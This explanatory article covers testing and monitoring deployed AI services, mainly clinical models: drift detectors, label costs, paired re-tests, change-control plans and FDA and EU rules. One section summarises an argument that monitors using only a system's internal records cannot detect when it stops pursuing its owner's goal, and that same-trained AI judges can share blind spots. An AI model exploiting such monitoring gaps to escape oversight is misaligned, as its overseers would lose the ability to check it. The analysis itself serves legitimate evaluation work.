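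Reweighting is also harder for large language models, because their training data are so varied that nobody can say how common a given kind of request was in them, or whether they included anything similar. In practice, the source has to be a specific set of test questions with agreed answers. If the buyer has a sample of its own requests, the supplier can reweight the test results within one task, for example by language or type of question.

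In a useful answer, the supplier might state that it tested the 3 March snapshot of the model on writing discharge summaries in English for adults at two named hospitals, and that two doctors checked 400 drafts and found a clinically important error in 6%. A children's hospital would see that this doesn't cover its patients. It might conclude that its own error rate could be anywhere from 3% to 15%. Mukundan and colleagues suggest that when the evidence supports only a range, an institution should ask whether its plan would be justified across the whole range. If a doctor rereads every draft against the patient's notes, the hospital might accept the model even at 15%. If it wants to send the summaries out unread, it needs to test the model on its own patients first.

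## Whether monitoring notices a loss of performance

A hospital that tests a model before using it learns how well the model works at the start, but somebody has to keep checking to find out whether that lasts. A supplier can answer the FactSheet question on this with "we monitor for drift", but the phrase has at least three meanings. The supplier may compare recent inputs with older inputs, recent outputs with older outputs, or outputs with correct answers. Only the last measures performance directly, but it's also the slowest and most expensive, so a supplier has good reason to settle for something else.

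### Comparing inputs

A common way to compare inputs is the population stability index (PSI), long popular in credit scoring. The supplier takes one input, such as the customer's age, and divides the older data into bins, often ten bins with equal numbers of records. If $e_i$ is the share of older records in bin $i$ and $a_i$ is the share of recent records in it, then

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

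A bin adds nothing to the population stability index (PSI) if its share of the data hasn't changed, and a positive amount if it has. Many companies treat a PSI above 0.2 as an alarm.

Take the invented model that errs on 2% of older customers and 20% of younger ones. With one bin for each group, a change from nine older customers per younger one to an even mix gives

$$(0.5-0.9)\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + (0.5-0.1)\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.24 + 0.64 = 0.88$$

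The alarm is right to go off, because the error rate has risen from 3.8% to 11%. But the same customers also trigger it for the competitor's model, whose error rate is 6% in both groups and so hasn't changed. The formula doesn't take the model into account, so it can't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

Like any test on inputs alone, the PSI also cannot detect pure concept drift. For the mushroom app in the southern valley, the PSI would be zero even though every answer was wrong.

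Small samples cause a different problem. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on a public dataset of about 30,000 people's incomes and 14 other facts about them. Each day's records were a random draw from the same data, so there was no drift to find. These are the average numbers of days on which the PSI raised an alarm anyway:

| Records per day | Days with a false alarm, out of 30 |
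|---|---|
| 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 29 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 300 | 0 |

With ten bins and 50 records, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18, so with 14 inputs at least one will almost always exceed 0.2. A small clinic that applied the standard rule to each day's patients would get false alarms almost every day, and its staff would soon start ignoring them.

Singh also simulated drift by gradually shifting people's ages by up to 20 years. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, raised an alarm on up to 90% of the days with drift. Maximum mean discrepancy, which compares all the inputs together, raised hardly any false alarms but also missed nearly all the drift at its default settings. A low false-alarm rate alone is therefore weak evidence that a method works well. The test used one dataset with artificial drift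 in one input, so the methods could easily rank differently elsewhere.

### Comparing outputs

Watching the outputs is even simpler. Suppose a sepsis model normally flags 24% of patients, and the hospital has 500 patients a week. If nothing changes, the weekly share should nearly always stay within three standard errors of the usual one:

$$0.24 \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{0.24 \times 0.76}{500}} \approx 0.24 \pm 0.057$$

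A week in which the model flags fewer than 18% or more than 30% of patients is worth investigating. This check takes very little effort and can catch some serious faults, such as a broken data feed that gives every patient the same score.

This check is weak evidence about accuracy, though. In the earlier example, the share of flagged patients fell to 11.4%, far outside these limits, and the precision was either 14% or still 67%, depending on why the share fell. The check also misses concept drift when the inputs stay the same, because an unchanged model gives the same outputs for the same inputs. If the model changes, its outputs may shift even though the inputs haven't, which is one way to notice an unannounced update.

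### Chest X-rays during the pandemic

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays taken before and after COVID-19 appeared, from a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. They tracked the AUROC of a model that looked for 14 findings, alongside three monitors that needed no correct answers. One monitor compressed each image into a short list of numbers and compared the lists over time. Another compared the model's outputs, and the third combined images and outputs.

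The combined monitor raised an alarm during the first wave, and again as the wave ended, though with a delay. The AUROC barely moved.

Kore and colleagues reasonably take this as an argument for monitoring inputs as well as performance. A new disease may require a category that the model doesn't have, and no score on the old categories would reveal that. But the result also shows that an input alarm is weak evidence about performance on the model's existing tasks, since here the alarm went off while average performance on them held steady.

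Averaging may also have hidden changes in performance on individual findings. When the researchers artificially changed the mix of hospital sites, scores averaged over all the findings moved by less than 3%, while scores for individual findings were more likely to change. A supplier that monitors only the overall score can miss that a model has got worse at, say, spotting a collapsed lung.

The monitors' sensitivity was hard to predict. A 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 set off the combined monitor, but for patients over 65 the increase had to reach 30%. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference. Sensitivity also depended heavily on sample size. With 4,000 images, the monitor detected a 40% increase in male patients, but with 500 it detected none of the increases they tried. A large hospital may take 4,000 chest X-rays in days, while a small one may need months.

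The title of *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a later study of chest X-rays, lists three kinds of change that an alarm might indicate. A change in the images can be detectable without affecting the task, and can affect the task without harming anyone.

### The price of correct answers

Monitoring performance directly requires labels, meaning correct answers for a sample of recent cases. How many it takes depends on the size of the fall. If accuracy was $p_0$ and is now $p_1$, the approximate number of labelled cases is

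$$n \approx \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\right)^2}{(p_0-p_1)^2}$$

Here 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The table applies the formula to a model that was right 90% of the time.

| Accuracy falls to | Labelled cases needed | Time at ten labels a day |
|---|---|---|
| 87% | about 840 | 12 weeks |
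| 85% | about 320 | 32 days |
| 80% | about 86 | 9 days |

Monitoring can catch a collapse quickly but takes months to catch a small decline. If a specialist needs ten minutes per case, reviewing 840 cases takes 140 hours. These figures assume that the old accuracy is known exactly. If the supplier has to estimate it from a sample of the same size, each sample needs about 1,770 cases.

A loss of performance is much harder to detect when the condition is rare. To detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 87%, the test needs about 840 sick patients, or about 42,000 patients in all if 2% are sick. A hospital that admits 50,000 people a year would need ten months to see that many, and one that admits 1,000 would need 42 years.

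Updating the evidence with each new label works somewhat better. A score starts at 1. Each wrong answer multiplies it by 1.3, since errors are 1.3 times as likely at 87% accuracy as at 90%, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.967. The score resets to 1 whenever it drops below 1, and an alarm is raised when it reaches 20. This is called a CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart because in practice people add logarithms instead of multiplying. After a fall to 87%, the alarm takes roughly 450 labels on average, or six to seven weeks at ten labels a day. With no fall, a false alarm comes about once every 4,000 labels, or about once a year at the same rate.

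Several research groups have tried CUSUM charts on clinical AI, according to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a simulation study of monitoring across hospitals. The study also notes that few reports describe monitoring systems in use, so most evidence on how well they work comes from simulations and old records.

These calculations help in judging a supplier's plan. Under the hypothetical plan described earlier, the supplier checks 500 outputs a month and restores the previous version if more than 8% are wrong. If the usual error rate is 6%, the supplier will restore the old version needlessly in about 3% of months. If the rate rises to 9%, the supplier will act in any given month about three times out of four, which makes this quite a good plan. Nobody could work this out from "we monitor performance regularly". The plans that Article 72 of the EU's AI Act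 requires would be easier to judge if they included the same kinds of figures.

A month without an alarm also doesn't prove that performance has held, because the error rate is estimated from a sample. If 30 of 300 checked outputs are wrong, the measured error rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 14%. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, argue that auditors should treat monitoring as a statistical problem, estimating the risk that a system has broken a stated limit. Someone has to choose that limit, and the choice can determine whether the system passes. Their example is COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, which looked discriminatory when journalists compared false alarms between racial groups and fair when its developer compared how well the scores matched actual outcomes.

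### False alarms when testing never stops

A supplier that runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every day for 30 days has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm. If it tests 14 inputs separately every day, it should expect about 21 false alarms a month. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which makes each test less sensitive to real changes.

Singh reports that this correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the paper's detailed results show the same number of false alarms with and without it for every method and sample size. The logic of the correction is sound, but this experiment isn't good evidence of how much it helps.

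Bonferroni also needs a fixed number of tests, and monitoring has no planned end. Another solution is to run the multiplying score without ever resetting it. If accuracy stays at 90%, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. But the score tends to fall the longer accuracy stays at 90%, which delays detection of a later drop. After 1,000 labels at 90% accuracy, the score would typically be around 0.014, and a fall to 87% would then take about 1,600 labels to detect instead of 650.

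*When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) offers a monitor with this sort of lasting guarantee, called PITMonitor. It tracks calibration, meaning whether events the model gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. In one test, on a partial shift that grew over time, it detected 96.2% of cases but took 1,919 observations on average. Its stated limits include changes that come after a long quiet period, and brief problems that soon reverse may never trigger it. An improvement in calibration can also trigger it, so someone has to check whether calibration got better or worse.

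Every alarm threshold involves a trade-off between false alarms and late or missed detections. *KAISEN* (2026) presents a system for auditing clinical risk models and tests its drift monitor at several thresholds on 48 simulated runs, each with a deliberate shift. At the middle threshold, the monitor caught 40 of the 48 shifts and raised 27 false alarms. The average delay for the shifts it caught was about 3,000 patients. The strictest threshold eliminated false alarms in one group of patients, but the paper warns against choosing it for that reason, because a worsening model keeps scoring patients until the alarm comes. How many false alarms to accept for an earlier warning depends on the consequences of an error, which a hospital usually knows better than the supplier does.

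### Late answers and substitute answers

For many services, the correct answer arrives late. A lender, for example, learns whether a borrower will repay only after months or years. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a model that handled 300 cases a day as its performance declined, with an alarm set to go off if precision fell by more than 5%. With immediate labels, the alarm went off soon after the decline began. With labels a week late, it went off several steps later, and with labels a month late, it never went off during the simulation. The last result is partly due to the simulation covering only about 33 days. But the paper's point about mental health still holds, because outcomes there can take a year and a monitor can't detect a decline before the labels that would reveal it are available.

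Kore and colleagues suggest using input monitoring to decide when to pay for labels. This is a sensible use of an input alarm where experts are expensive. But it would leave concept drift undetected, so a supplier should probably also label a small random sample continuously.

Software can supply substitute labels. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of research on running AI systems, describes a method in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiologists' written reports and compares them with an imaging model's predictions. Hospital staff then examine the disagreements. According to the review, the substitute labels may be wrong.

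Those errors can also change over time. Suppose the imaging model is right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the extracted labels are wrong 5% of the time, and the two kinds of error are unrelated. The model and the labels will then agree on 86% of cases. If the model's accuracy falls to 87%, agreement drops to about 83%. If the label error rate rises to 8% instead, agreement drops to about 84%, so the two problems look nearly the same from the agreement rate alone.

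A better design uses human labels to correct the software's. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) builds a monitor on this idea. In its simplest form, if a judge model marks $N$ outputs and people check $n$ of them, the estimated error rate is

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde L_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(L_j - \tilde L_j\right)$$

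where $\tilde L$ is the judge's mark (1 for wrong, 0 for right) and $L$ is the person's. Say the judge marks 9% of 10,000 answers wrong. On 300 of those answers, doctors find 12% wrong and the judge finds 8%. The judge is missing about four points, so the estimate is 13%.

The method needs fewer human labels when the judge agrees with people more often. With an error rate near 10% and a judge that disagrees with people on 5% of cases, it reduces the number of labels needed by a little under half. In an experiment on a small model that answers questions about images, the researchers started adding questions at step 200 that the model couldn't answer. The method shortened the average time to an alarm and kept the false alarm rate below its target of 15%. Real declines are rarely so abrupt, and a 15% chance of a false alarm may be too high for a busy hospital.

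### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Even prompt and accurate records can mislead if people act on the predictions. Suppose a model flags 200 patients as likely to get dangerously worse. Without treatment, 80 of them would, as would 20 patients the model didn't flag. Doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent 60 of the 80 from getting dangerously worse.

| | Without treatment | As recorded |
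|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who got worse | 80 of 200 | 20 of 200 |
| Unflagged patients who got worse | 20 | 20 |
| Precision | 40% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |

The model worked as intended, but the monitor will show a large drop in performance. If the treatment improves, measured performance will fall further. If the supplier retrains the model on these records, the new version may classify such patients as low risk.

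The bias can also make performance look better than it is, as it may have with the alerts from Epic's sepsis model. A radiologist who sees the AI's answer before writing a report may repeat its mistake, and a monitor that takes its labels from the report will then count the mistake as a correct answer.

The cleanest fix is to hide the model's advice for a random group of patients and measure performance on them. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* notes that ethical, legal and practical concerns can rule this out, and few hospitals would want to withhold a warning they believed in. Recording whether staff saw each prediction and what they did next is less intrusive, but an analyst must then estimate what would have happened without the advice. A supplier that reports "performance in use" should at least say whether users could see and act on the predictions.

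### Why a system's own records aren't enough

In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a general argument about monitors that rely only on a system's internal record, meaning every input, output, intermediate state and log the system can read. They use "drift" to mean that a system no longer pursues the goal its owner set, not that its accuracy has fallen. But they extend the argument to classifiers, which can be subject to concept drift.

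The argument assumes that there are two possible situations with identical records but drift in only one of them. It also assumes that the monitor's verdict depends only on the record and the monitor's fixed settings. As in the mushroom example, the verdict is then the same in both situations, so it is wrong in one of them. Adding monitors that use the same record doesn't help.

The proof does little more than restate its assumptions, so the main question is whether they hold for a particular service. They hold for the mushroom app but fail for a service that predicts delivery times and records when each parcel arrives, because that service's records contain the correct answers. Li and colleagues state that one has to check the assumptions for each deployment.

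The conclusion also applies only to a strict sense of "certify", which means being right in every permitted situation, with no misses or false alarms. Li and colleagues accept that a monitor with reference labels or reasonable assumptions about the data can still give useful statistical guarantees for narrower kinds of drift.

The proof about records exposes a weakness in using one AI model to judge another. Suppose a judge model trained in 2025 checks a service that answers tax questions. If the tax rules change in 2026, both models may keep agreeing on the old answer. More judges with the same training would agree too. Giving the judge the new rules would solve the problem, because they come from outside the record. Li and colleagues conclude more broadly that people must ultimately set and revise the standards for such systems. That may be right, but the proof shows only that some outside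 information is necessary, and a sensor or an official database could provide it.

### The FDA's work on devices in use

ONC deferred to the FDA on the safety of algorithms, and the FDA often authorises AI medical devices for sale on limited evidence. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found that only 34 of the devices cleared by December 2025 were linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time. Three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

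On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on practical ways to measure how AI-enabled medical devices perform after sale, including how to detect changes over time, according to Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). It also asked what should trigger a response and how people interact with the devices, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*.

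RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that two manufacturers' trade associations saw no need for a new system, because companies already have to gather feedback and handle complaints about every medical device. Complaints work for a device that visibly breaks, but they are unlikely to catch a fall in accuracy from 90% to 87%. A doctor who uses the device ten times a week would see 1.3 errors a week on average instead of one, which is probably too small a difference to prompt a complaint. 24x7's *AHA urges FDA adopt risk based oversight AI enabled medical devices* reports that the American Hospital Association disagreed with the manufacturers and argued that there were gaps in how the FDA monitors devices in use.

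The FDA is also paying for research on some of the problems above. It awarded Cognita Imaging \$1.29 million to develop a "jury" of language models that evaluates AI-written radiology reports, using a million exams (Pennic, 2026, *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging \$1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*). If the jury proves reliable, it could make labels far cheaper. The FDA is working with the University of Maryland to find the causes of model drift (University of Maryland, *New UMD-FDA Collaboration to Advance Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). Knowing the cause could help a hospital decide whether to retrain a model or repair a scanner.

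The most direct step is a contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use, announced on 3 December 2026 by ECRI (2026), a nonprofit that works on health care safety. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had described the work two weeks earlier but gave no timetable or contract value. ECRI was then looking for US hospitals to help build a way to measure devices over time, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) adds that the project will analyse 12 months of data from participating hospitals and publish dashboards and independent evaluations.

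Public results from a body that doesn't sell the devices would give buyers information they can't get from a supplier's FactSheet or a hospital's private test. But ECRI will have to choose a few devices or look only for large declines. Yesil puts the number of authorised AI devices at more than 1,600, and testing each one once for a three-point fall in accuracy would take over 1.3 million labelled cases.

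ECRI also now accepts reports about AI through its existing network for reporting problems with medical devices. Such reports can reveal a new kind of failure quickly, but they don't give an error rate. Twenty reports might come from a thousand uses or from a million, and many errors go unreported because nobody recognises them.

Schabacker asked suppliers for disclosure similar to a nutrition label, close to what the IBM team proposed in 2018. Schabacker also urged hospitals to decide in advance who can take a device offline, which they can do now. The dashboards will take longer because ECRI is recruiting hospitals until March 2027. If it starts collecting data only then, it won't have a full year of results before spring 2028.

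## What a re-test after new data or an update shows

A supplier that changes its own service knows about the change in advance and can test the service before and after, whereas monitoring is for unplanned declines in performance. The FactSheet covers such tests in its question about how to check a service for "correct, expected output when new data is added". The right check depends on how the new data affect the service.

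### What new data can change

In the simplest case, retraining, the supplier trains a new version on more or newer data to replace the old one. Both versions are fixed, so the supplier can run them on the same cases before deciding which to use.

Under continuous learning, software updates the model automatically as data arrive, so a test result may describe a model that has since been replaced. The supplier can hold back each update until it passes a test. It can also test the updating process on past data, for example by training on data up to March and testing on April, then training on data up to April and testing on May. The results show how such updates performed on past data, which is some guide to how the next one will perform. Continuous learning is rare in medicine, where makers generally lock their models after authorisation, according to *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing medical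 AI after sale.

Services built on language models often change while the model stays the same. The supplier may rewrite the prompt (the standing instructions added to each request), alter retrieval (the search for documents the model can use), or change the routing that decides which model handles a request. Any of these can change the answers, yet the supplier could truthfully say that the model is unchanged. Arnold and colleagues want a new FactSheet after any change to the service, which would cover all three. The re-test has to run through the whole service, because testing the model alone would show no difference.

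Adding records to a database also calls for different checks in different services. The fictional fingerprint service compares a scan only with the print stored under the claimed identity. Enrolling 300 more people doesn't change anyone else's results, so the lock manufacturer needs to test only the new people. In document search, a new file can displace the one that used to supply the right answer. After a company adds its 2027 travel policy, the service may quote that policy when asked about 2026 expenses, so the company has to test old questions again as well as new ones.

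### Running both versions on the same cases

Suppose the old version gets 900 of 1,000 test cases right and the new version gets 910. The totals hide most of what happened:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 |

The update corrected 50 cases and got 40 newly wrong. The other 910 cases, on which the versions did equally well or badly, can't show which is better. If the two versions were equally good, each of the 90 changed cases would be like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

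$$\frac{(50-40)^2}{50+40} \approx 1.11$$

By chance alone, this statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time, so a value of 1.11 could easily be due to chance. If the update had corrected 12 cases and broken two, the net gain would still have been ten, but the statistic would have been 7.1, which is good evidence of improvement. A supplier that reports only "accuracy rose from 90% to 91%" leaves out how many cases the update corrected and how many it broke, which a buyer needs to know to tell these situations apart.

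A difference that chance could explain doesn't prove that the versions are equally good. Here the true change could plausibly be anything from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 2.9. If the supplier only wants to show that the update does little harm, it can use a non-inferiority test, which sets the largest acceptable loss beforehand and checks whether the data rule out a larger one. The update would pass with a limit of one point but fail with a limit of half a point.

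The update also gives wrong results to 40 users who previously got correct ones. If 30 of them have the same older scanner, a clinic with that scanner should refuse the update, even though it improves results on average. The supplier should therefore break down the newly wrong cases by group.

A language model can give different answers to the same request on different runs. The supplier can measure this variation by running the old version twice. If 35 cases go from right to wrong between the two runs and 35 go from wrong to right, most of the 90 changes in the table are probably noise.

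### A re-test of Fibresolve

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a re-test of Fibresolve, software that reads chest scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. Version 1 used only the scan, while version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The research team, which includes staff of Fibresolve's maker, IMVARIA, ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

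Version 2 caught 37 of the 83, up from 34, and raised 26 false alarms, down from 29. Sensitivity rose by 3.6 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 1.2 to a gain of 9.1. The maker had agreed in advance to accept a loss of up to ten points, so the update passed easily.

A ten-point limit is generous for software that started with a sensitivity of 41%. With enough patients, a version with a sensitivity of only 32% could have passed too.

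The team also reports a McNemar p-value of 1.00, but that value fits a test of how often the versions gave a positive answer, which was 63 times each, rather than how often they were right. The published counts imply that version 2 corrected eight earlier errors and made two new ones. With those counts, the exact form of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.11, which is considerably more encouraging, though chance could still explain the difference.

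### Why test sets wear out

The Fibresolve patients came from registries and trials that collected cases between 2005 and 2018. Scanners, treatments and patients may have changed since then, so the good result in 2026 is based on somewhat old data.

An outdated test set can also make a good update look bad. If the supplier of the tax service described earlier retrains it on the 2026 rules but tests it with a 2025 answer key, the paired test will count every correctly updated answer as newly wrong.

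Reusing test cases to choose between updates causes a different problem, because the best score is partly luck. Suppose a supplier tries 20 candidate updates on the same 1,000 cases, and each has a true accuracy of 90%, with errors unrelated to the others'. The best score will be about 91.8% on average. The supplier releases that update and reports its score, but its accuracy on new cases will be about 90%.

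Repeated feedback from a test can raise a score even when the answers are random. Suppose someone generates 100 sets of random answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions, reverses every set that scores below 50%, and then takes the majority answer to each question. The majority will be right about 60% of the time on these questions but only 50% of the time on any others. No supplier does this on purpose, but a team that keeps adjusting a model and checking it on the same test set is doing a mild version of it.

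Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues list the reuse of their 300 patients as their first limitation. One reuse probably does little harm. But they also recommend re-testing each revision on a locked set of known cases, as far more efficient than a new clinical study. With repeated reuse, the scores would be much less trustworthy by version 6 or 7.

The best remedy is a refreshed holdout, for which the supplier finalises the new version, then collects new cases with correct answers and runs both versions on them. This deals with both the ageing and the reuse of the test set, provided the old version still runs. The drawback is the cost of labelling. If the two versions disagree on 9% of cases, the supplier needs about 7,000 labelled cases for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of one percentage point. Testing each version on a separate sample would take almost four times as many cases in total.

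A reusable holdout, which Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed in 2015, keeps old test cases useful for more re-tests. Developers never see the holdout directly. They submit a version to software that scores it on both the training data and the holdout. If the two scores are close, the software returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more than a set amount, it returns the holdout score with random noise added, and it does this only a limited number of times.

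The method allows many more tests on the same cases, but it doesn't stop those cases from ageing. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, add that methods of this kind can't evaluate an update that uses a measurement missing from the old data. Fibresolve had a similar problem. Twenty-nine of the 300 patients had no record of lung capacity, so version 2 fell back on version 1 for them and they contributed nothing to the comparison.

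### Small losses that add up

A non-inferiority test allows a small loss, so losses can add up over successive updates. If each update may be one percentage point worse than the one before, a service can fall from 90% to 80% over ten updates that all pass. Drug researchers call this "bio-creep". It can happen when each new drug only has to be not much worse than the last.

This can happen without bad intentions. Feng and colleagues mention makers who want a simpler or cheaper product with fewer inputs, and developers who repeatedly fit their model too closely to the training data.

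They simulated several rules for approving updates, allowing a loss of up to five points in both sensitivity and specificity. In one simulation, each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse switched with each update. In another, the proposals improved for a while and then repeatedly got worse and better. The table gives the average sensitivity of the version in use at the end.

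| What each update had to match | Steady decline (started at 79%) | Gains, then ups and downs (started at 70%) |
|---|---|---|
| The version in use | 72% | 80% |
| The original version | 78% | 75% |
| Every version approved so far | 78% | 80% |

Comparing updates only with the version in use let performance decline gradually. Using the original as the only baseline prevented this but allowed the service to lose later gains. For example, a service that has improved from 70% to 80% can fall back to 70% and still match the original. The supplier therefore needs to compare updates with both the original and later versions.

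The rule in the last row also limits mistaken approvals over a run of tests. It starts with a fixed allowance for the risk of error, uses some of it on each proposed update, and recovers it once that test is far enough in the past. A supplier that proposes many updates in quick succession has to provide stronger evidence for each. The rule delays good updates. When every proposal was a large improvement, sensitivity over the whole simulation averaged 75% under this rule, compared with 79% when the simulated regulator approved everything immediately.

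These results assume a stable population, which seriously limits what they show about drift. In another simulation, the ranking of the versions kept changing, so an update could look better when tested and turn out worse later. The strict rule ended with a sensitivity of 63%, while never updating would have given 77%. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), a follow-up on rules for shifting data, repeats the warning that the earlier guarantees hold only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could review a product thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

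### Agreeing on the changes in advance

A supplier that chooses the test after seeing the results can usually find one that its update passes. The US system for medical devices offers a way to settle the test first, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the maker of an AI device can submit a plan with three parts:

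- a description of the planned modifications, including the performance they should reach
- a protocol for making and testing them, covering data, retraining, evaluation and release, with criteria for passing
- an impact assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the tests address those risks

The FDA's August 2025 edition of the guidance keeps this structure. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can then release any update that follows the plan without filing a new application, and records the change in its own quality system. An important change outside the plan, or one that fails the agreed criteria, will probably need a new application. If the maker sells the changed device without one, the FDA can go to court or seize the product.

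Fibresolve version 2 went through such a plan. Its protocol required the new version to meet the targets for overall sensitivity and specificity that the FDA had accepted for the original, which gives some protection against gradual decline. The law has a similar safeguard. When a new device reaches the market by comparison with an existing one, its maker must use the version of the existing device from before any changes under the plan. But once the FDA has cleared an updated version in a later application, that version can serve as the comparison.

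Plans can cover both automatic and manual updates, but only if the maker can describe the updates beforehand. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan doesn't give blanket permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted model replacement. So a company whose product runs on another firm's language model probably couldn't use a plan to switch to whatever model that firm releases next year.

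Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan, though the counts disagree. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, according to Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026). But *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 28 plans among 168 devices from 2024 alone, or 16.7%, and *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counts another 22 among radiology devices from 2025. Together these make 50, more than the 43 found for all three years. The FDA's records may explain the difference, since the radiology review found that the agency's database and its summaries of individual devices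 disagreed for nine of 34 devices. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) found references to a plan for 12 of the 86 devices authorised in that quarter.

These plans are only partly public. Of the 43 that Dabek and colleagues found, 90% had a public list of modifications and 83% had a public protocol, according to Eglovitch. The radiology review gave public documentation an average score of five out of eight. The public summaries contained nothing about continuous monitoring or how much drift would trigger retraining, so a hospital could not learn from them when a maker would have to retrain its model.

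### The EU's version

Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems. A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. Changes are exempt if the supplier settled them at the initial assessment and described them in the Annex IV documentation. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't say how detailed the description has to be. It is unclear whether "We will retrain periodically on new data" would be enough. The paper calls the FDA's plan the most developed model for filling this gap.

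The EU may also add change plans to its separate law on medical devices. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* says that many makers currently sell models that never change, to avoid the burden of a new assessment. It says the reform will probably help only partly, because makers of innovative devices often can't foresee the changes they will want.

### What a plan leaves to trust

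An outsider who can read the plan can check whether an update was on the list, and whether the reported test used the promised measures, number of cases and limit on losses. They can also judge the plan itself, for instance by noticing that a ten-point limit is loose.

But the supplier still runs the test, decides whether the update passed and keeps the records. It doesn't have to show the FDA the result before release. Customers generally can't tell how many candidate updates failed on the same cases before one passed, or whether some of those cases got into the training data. They also have to trust that the version they use is the one the supplier tested, unless they can detect undisclosed changes themselves.

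Some of this could go into a FactSheet, under the "Lineage" question about how each update affected performance. The fictional fingerprint supplier answered "Proprietary". A better answer would give the numbers of corrected and newly wrong cases for each group of users, a comparison with the original version's results, and the number of times the supplier had already used the test set. A buyer could then redo the arithmetic, but would still have to take the supplier's word for the counts.

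## Checking the answers from outside, through the service

A buyer who doubts a supplier's figures can try to reproduce them. Under "Testing by third parties", in the performance part of the FactSheet, the supplier states whether and how outsiders can verify its metrics, for example through the service's API. The supplier also lists any suitable public test data and any outside tests done so far.

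In the samples by Arnold and colleagues, the fingerprint supplier says third parties can call the service through the same interface as its customers. It offers FVC2002 DB1, the dataset it used for its own figures, for independent testing, and says no outsider has tested the service yet. The trending-topics supplier answers "to some extent". Its customers can look up past predictions for any trend, but everyone else has only the data it publishes at the end of each year.

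Outsiders can only partly check the fingerprint supplier's answer through the service, though it sounds more open. The service returns only a 1 for a match or a 0 for no match. To find an equal error rate, such as the supplier's 3.7%, a tester has to vary how close a match must be, which a caller can't do. An outsider can measure false matches and false rejections only at the setting in use, which the FactSheet doesn't state. Finding 1% false matches and 6% false rejections would fit another of the supplier's published results, but finding 15% false rejections with the same rate of false matches would mean something was wrong.

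### What a re-test needs

Suppose a supplier claims that its service is right 90% of the time on chest X-rays of adults at city hospitals. A tester collects 400 such X-rays, asks specialists for the correct answers, and sends the images through the API. The service gets 344 right, or 86%. The 95% confidence interval is

$$0.86 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.86 \times 0.14}{400}} \approx 0.86 \pm 0.034$$

which runs from 82.6% to 89.4%. The claimed 90% is outside it, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the shortfall. With only 100 cases and the same 86%, the interval would have run from about 79% to 93%, and the tester couldn't have contradicted the claim.

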